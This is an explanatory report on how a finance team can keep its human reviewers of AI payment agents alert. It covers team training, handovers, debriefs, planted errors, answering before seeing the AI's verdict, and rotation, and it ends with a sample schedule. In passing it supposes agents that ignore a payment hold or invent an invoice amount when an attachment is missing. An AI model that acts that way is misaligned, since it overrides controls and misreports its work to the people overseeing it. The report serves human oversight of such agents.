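The manager can learn a good deal about the agents by checking randomly chosen payments, but only if the manager checks them attentively every day. Airlines, hospitals and airports have developed practices to keep people alert to rare errors. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from all-human teams, and much of it measures something other than how many errors people catch.

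### Team training

Airlines developed crew resource management training after accidents like the one near Portland. It teaches crews to share out the work and check each other's actions, as well as to speak up. Hospitals later adopted it. In 2008 Eduardo Salas and colleagues pooled 45 studies of team training in general and found that training correlated .44 with teamwork processes and .39 with performance. The National Academies cite this analysis as evidence that team training improves performance.

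Two later meta-analyses of healthcare training give effects in standard deviations.

| Meta-analysis | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), crew resource management in acute care | Knowledge | 1.05 |
| | Behaviour | 1.25 |
| | Attitudes | 0.22 |
| Hughes and colleagues (2016), all team training in healthcare | Learning | 0.89 |
| | Use of the training at work | 0.67 |
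| | Results for patients and the organisation | 0.37 |

Hughes and colleagues found that training had smaller effects on outcomes further removed from classroom learning. An effect of 0.89 means a trained person would outscore an untrained one about 74 times in 100, and an effect of 0.37 means about 60 times in 100. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether crew resource management improved patients' outcomes or how long its effects lasted.

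A half-day course is cheap for the finance team, and it might help the clerk challenge a payment the manager has approved. But it would not teach either of them that the matching agent ignores bank details.

### Practising with things going wrong

Training can also include deliberate disturbances. In 2010 Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared three ways of training 26 drone teams. Some teams learned a fixed procedure. Others cross-trained, with members learning each other's jobs. The rest had "perturbation training", in which the researchers disrupted the team's usual ways of coordinating so that members had to find new ones. All the teams then flew three missions with unfamiliar problems. The perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than the others in two missions, and the cross-trained teams had the highest average in the third. The teams trained on a fixed procedure adapted least.

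In an experiment closer to supervision, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the program's advice more thoroughly. The researchers cautioned that such training might not completely remove complacency.

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of training tried on 30 drone teams, with a hidden experimenter playing the synthetic pilot. In coordination training, the pilot set an example during one practice mission by offering and requesting information early. In calibration training, the teams learned about the pilot's shortcomings and practised persisting with it when it failed.

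Teams with coordination training photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures than teams with ordinary training. Calibration training kept people's trust steadier after failures, but their teams performed no better than those with ordinary training. This suggests that a general warning that an agent can make mistakes may not help much. A list of the specific errors that the matching agent misses might help more, but Johnson and colleagues didn't test one. Their teams also had to work around failures that disrupted the mission, which is easier to practise than finding an error nobody has noticed.

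The finance team could spend an afternoon each quarter practising on a copy of its system with planted faults, such as an out-of-date supplier record and a payment agent that ignores a hold. But if the exercise is the same each time, people will learn only that exercise, much as the procedure-trained drone teams learned one routine.

### Courses on working with agents

Researchers have begun to study how to train people to work with agents. Wu, Lange and colleagues ran two pilot studies in which some players of a design game received early guidance on using AI help and others learned at their own pace (*Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, 2024). Guidance made teamwork much more robust but did not improve performance on the task. Lange, Zhang and colleagues later found the same benefit for teamwork in a logistics task (*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*).

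*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills needed to work with an agent. The study aimed to improve collaboration, not error detection.

The broadest review so far is *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues, published in *Human Factors* in August 2026. In 192 articles, they identified inflexible communication, limited shared understanding and badly calibrated trust as recurring obstacles. They considered cross-training and "co-learning", in which people and AI adapt to each other, promising, but the studies' methods differed too much to support clear conclusions. People also need to judge how well they themselves are thinking and when to rely on the AI, but according to the review, researchers have not yet fully worked out how to measure these abilities.

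Wrong AI advice may mislead people even after a good course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 AI-trained doctors. Those who received correct recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. Training did not prevent this gap, though it may have narrowed it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

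### Handovers

The best-known study of handovers tested I-PASS, a programme for hospital doctors changing shifts. Its name stands for the five parts of a handover, which have fairly natural equivalents in the finance team.

| Part of the handover | In hospital | From the agents and the clerk to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Which payments would do most harm if wrong |
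| Patient summary | What has happened so far | What the agents did, and from which documents |
| Action list | What remains to do, and who will do it | Which suppliers still need a phone call |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do then | What to do if a supplier doesn't answer by four |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The manager repeats which payments are on hold |

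Starmer and colleagues (2014) followed 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after the programme was introduced. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals just had healthier patients in the second period. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

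This evidence is unusually good because the researchers counted errors and harm instead of asking staff how they felt. But the study had no control hospitals, and errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals that took part. The programme also included workshops, observation and feedback, so a company that copies only the five headings shouldn't expect the same result.

No comparable trial of handovers between agents and people seems to exist. An agent can fill in all five headings fluently and still leave out the most important fact. The fifth part is less useful when the agent is the receiver, because an agent may repeat an instruction without acting on it.

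### Debriefs

In a debrief, a team reviews a recent piece of work to find out what happened and what to change. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. The 25 per cent improvement that people often quote for this result seems to mean that the average person with a debrief would do better than 75 per cent of those without one, instead of 50 per cent. Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a somewhat larger effect, 0.79, in 61 studies.

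In an online course, Anthropic recommends a weekly version for mixed teams, in which people and agents share what works and what needs adjusting. It also advises widening what an agent may do after it has handled a kind of task well several times in a row. That is a low bar, because ten correct results in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent.

A debrief can cover only the errors somebody has found. If the finance team has missed every duplicate payment, nobody will mention duplicates at its weekly meeting. The team needs a supply of known errors to discuss, including ones its members missed.

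### Planted errors

Airport X-ray screeners and their employers have the same difficulty as the finance manager. Real weapons are so rare that nobody can tell how many get through. Many airports use software called threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software shows a message that the image was artificial, and the screener can check the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the software shows a message that they missed the image.

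The method gives the employer a detection rate. It also gives screeners more varied feedback, which may counter their reluctance to report a threat when threats are rare. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that several ways of countering this reluctance failed in the laboratory. They succeeded by interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned after each case whether they had been right. People then kept a better threshold for reporting targets when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

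Planted errors also make errors more common, and signal detection theory gives an idea of the effect. If rare errors become *m* times as common and their costs stay the same, the best threshold for querying a payment falls by about

ln(*m*) / sensitivity

Suppose a manager with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1 reviews 200 payments, one of them false. The manager has a 50 per cent chance of catching it and makes about five needless queries. If an auditor adds three more false payments, *m* is 4 and the threshold should fall by 0.7. The chance of catching each false payment rises to about 76 per cent, but the needless queries rise to about 19. The extra queries would take over an hour at five minutes each. Real people probably adjust less than the formula predicts, but the extra time is a good reason to plant errors in a small sample rather than throughout the batch.

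Airports also show the limits of the method. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) concluded that a screener's score means little unless it is based on many projected images, and that the images must represent the things screeners are supposed to find. According to leaked results, undercover investigators got banned items past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015, although projected images had been in use for years. Those tests included body searches, so they don't measure X-ray screening alone, but they show that a checkpoint can fail badly even when it uses projected images.

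Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents. Someone who misses them could then take a break, change tasks or retrain. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, makes a similar proposal to company executives and adds that they should set limits beyond which the machine must defer to a person. Neither tested the idea. In the finance team it could work as follows:

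1. An internal auditor prepares a false payment modelled on a real kind of error, such as a forged invoice with a new account number.
2. The payment system adds it to the copy that the reviewer sees. It must stay out of the supplier record, where the agents might build on it.
3. The system blocks the payment from reaching the bank, whatever the reviewer decides.
4. Once the reviewer has queried or approved it, the screen reveals that it was a test.

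Suppose the auditor plants 20 false payments in a month and the manager catches 12. The detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The rate also allows an estimate of the errors nobody saw. If the manager found *f* real errors and caught a share *d* of the planted ones, the total number of real errors in the payments reviewed was about

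*f* / *d*

If a checker catches 60 per cent of the planted errors and also finds six real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, of which the checker missed about four. The programmer Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in the early 1970s. It works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and real forgers may be more inventive than the auditor who plants them.

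Staff may also come to treat a real fraud as another test, so the rule has to be that they treat every suspicious payment as real until the screen shows that it is a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how well people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may aim for a good score instead of good reviewing. For example, a manager whose bonus depended on the detection rate would have a reason to learn what the auditor's forgeries look like.

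The same paper suggests planting tests for the agents, such as asking one to summarise a file that somebody has deliberately deleted. The finance team could give the invoice agent an e-mail without its attachment and see whether the agent reports that the attachment is missing or invents an amount.

### Forming one's own view first

Another way to keep people thinking is to make them answer before they see the AI's answer, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing. The evidence on it conflicts.

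In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Of three other groups, one had to decide for themselves first, one had to wait 30 seconds and one had to click to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, these three groups combined followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for participants who saw the suggestion at once.

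In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 48 physicians to see an AI's verdict on a heart sound either before or after giving their own. Each physician judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI got steadily worse and was always wrong in the last block. In that block, physicians who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time, and those who saw the AI's verdict first were right 65 per cent.

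| | Buçinca and colleagues | Schlicker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 people recruited online | 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students |
| The AI's accuracy | 75% throughout | 90%, 60%, 50%, then 0% |
| What the comparison group saw at once | A suggestion with an explanation | A verdict of normal or abnormal |
| Followed wrong advice, with forcing | 48% | 48% (last block) |
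| Followed wrong advice, without forcing | 64% | 35% (last block) |
| Effect of forcing on accuracy over all cases | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy in any of the studies. In the meal study, people with forcing chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time and those without it 56 per cent. Judging by the averages, forcing helped when the AI was wrong and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when it was right. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still chose the right ingredient only 27 per cent of the time, while people without any AI chose it in 49 per cent of the same cases.

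The gap between 52 and 65 per cent could also be due to chance. It amounts to about one heart sound in ten, with 24 people in each group, and a simple test of that block alone, calculated from the published averages, gives a *p*-value of about .09. The two groups did differ significantly in how their accuracy changed over the four blocks, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. The study is therefore better evidence that forcing brought no benefit than that it does harm.

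Several differences might explain why forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice in only one of the studies. In the meal study, people could see that the AI had overlooked an ingredient on the plate. A heart murmur is harder to verify, so physicians who disagreed with the AI could not easily tell who was right. The physicians had also read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their own first answers fell, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

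Forcing may also work mainly by counteracting persuasive explanations, which the heart study didn't include. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before judging for themselves, especially if it came with an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which apparently covers the same research, adds that clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. That research suggests asking people to commit to a view first. No one has settled which of these differences matters, because the two experiments differed in all of them at once.

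The physicians' first answers were better than their final ones in the three blocks where the AI was least reliable. Forcing them to answer first had produced useful evidence, but they discarded some of it when they revised their answers. A company could keep that evidence by storing the first answer and sending any disagreement with the agent to an outside check. For example, if the manager first judges an account number doubtful and the matching agent has passed it, the clerk would phone the supplier even if the manager has since changed his or her mind. Neither study tested this rule, and the extra work it creates depends on how often the manager and the agent disagree.

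### Rotation, separate roles and a named owner

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Besides planted errors, they recommend breaks, shifts and rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI. They point out that these measures don't rely on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so a tired person can still benefit from them. Their position paper doesn't test the measures on people who supervise agents.

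Some older research supports moving between assisted and unassisted work. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people in a simulated cockpit were poor at catching the failures of an automatic gauge monitor. After they did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes, they caught significantly more failures when the automation resumed. For the finance team, this would mean preparing some payments by hand, which would also help maintain skill. Rotating people between jobs is harder with a staff of two. If the clerk and the manager swapped roles every week, neither would get to know the suppliers as well as the clerk does now.

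Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the person who reviews an agent's output from anyone who benefits when it is approved. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed payment, assignment and checking together, we can't tell which change mattered most. It also dealt with deliberate false reports, whereas a manager with a target for prompt payment may just check less carefully.

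Wiles and colleagues propose a named owner for each agent. Mitchell and colleagues don't, but they do want overseers to have the expertise to judge the agent's work. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, comes close to proposing an owner by advising facilities to designate qualified staff for each high-risk system. Naming an owner takes almost no effort, but it may lead everyone else to stop checking the agent's work. Nobody seems to have tested whether fewer errors get through when an agent has a named owner.

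### One hour a day in the finance team

Suppose the finance team can spend 60 minutes of staff time a day reviewing a batch of 200 payments, six of which go to new accounts. The minutes below are assumptions, and nobody has tested the combination.

| Minutes | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Clerk | Phones the six suppliers with new accounts, using numbers from old contracts |
| 3 | Clerk and manager | Go through a handover note, and the manager repeats which payments are on hold |
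| 18 | Manager | Checks 12 payments against the invoice, the order and the delivery record |
| 5 | Internal auditor | Prepares planted payments |
| 4 | Clerk and manager | Save this time for a longer debrief on Friday |

The clerk spends half the hour on phone calls because they let the clerk check the six riskiest payments against a source outside the agents' records. The payment system holds these payments until the clerk has recorded an answer.

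The system draws the manager's sample at random after the agents have finished. It hides the matching agent's verdict until the manager has recorded a decision, and it keeps that first decision. The sample contains an average of one planted payment a day, but the number varies from zero to two because a manager who knew there was always exactly one could stop looking after finding it. One day a week, the manager uses the 18 minutes to prepare six payments by hand from the original invoices and then compares them with the invoice agent's drafts.

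In a month of 20 working days, the manager examines about 200 real payments this way. If the manager finds no errors and never misses one, the agents' true error rate for such payments is probably below 1.5 per cent. If the manager catches only 60 per cent of the planted errors, that limit rises to 2.5 per cent, which would still allow about five bad payments a day. The sample therefore helps measure how well the agents and the manager perform, but it will stop very few errors. Duplicate invoices need a software rule that compares every new invoice with the old ones, which takes no review time once it is set up.

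On Friday, before they talk, the clerk and the manager each write down the errors they saw that week. They then go through any planted payment the manager missed and decide whether the cause was a wrong belief about the agents, a hurried look or a missing document. Once a quarter, the auditor reports the detection rate to the finance director. If it has fallen below a level they agreed in advance, say half, the director lets the agents send fewer payments without a person's check until the rate recovers.

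The director also has to remove prompt payment from the manager's performance review, or give final approval to someone without that target. The hour also has to stay the same length when the work grows. If nine suppliers change banks on the same day, the clerk phones six, and the payment system holds the other three payments until the next day.
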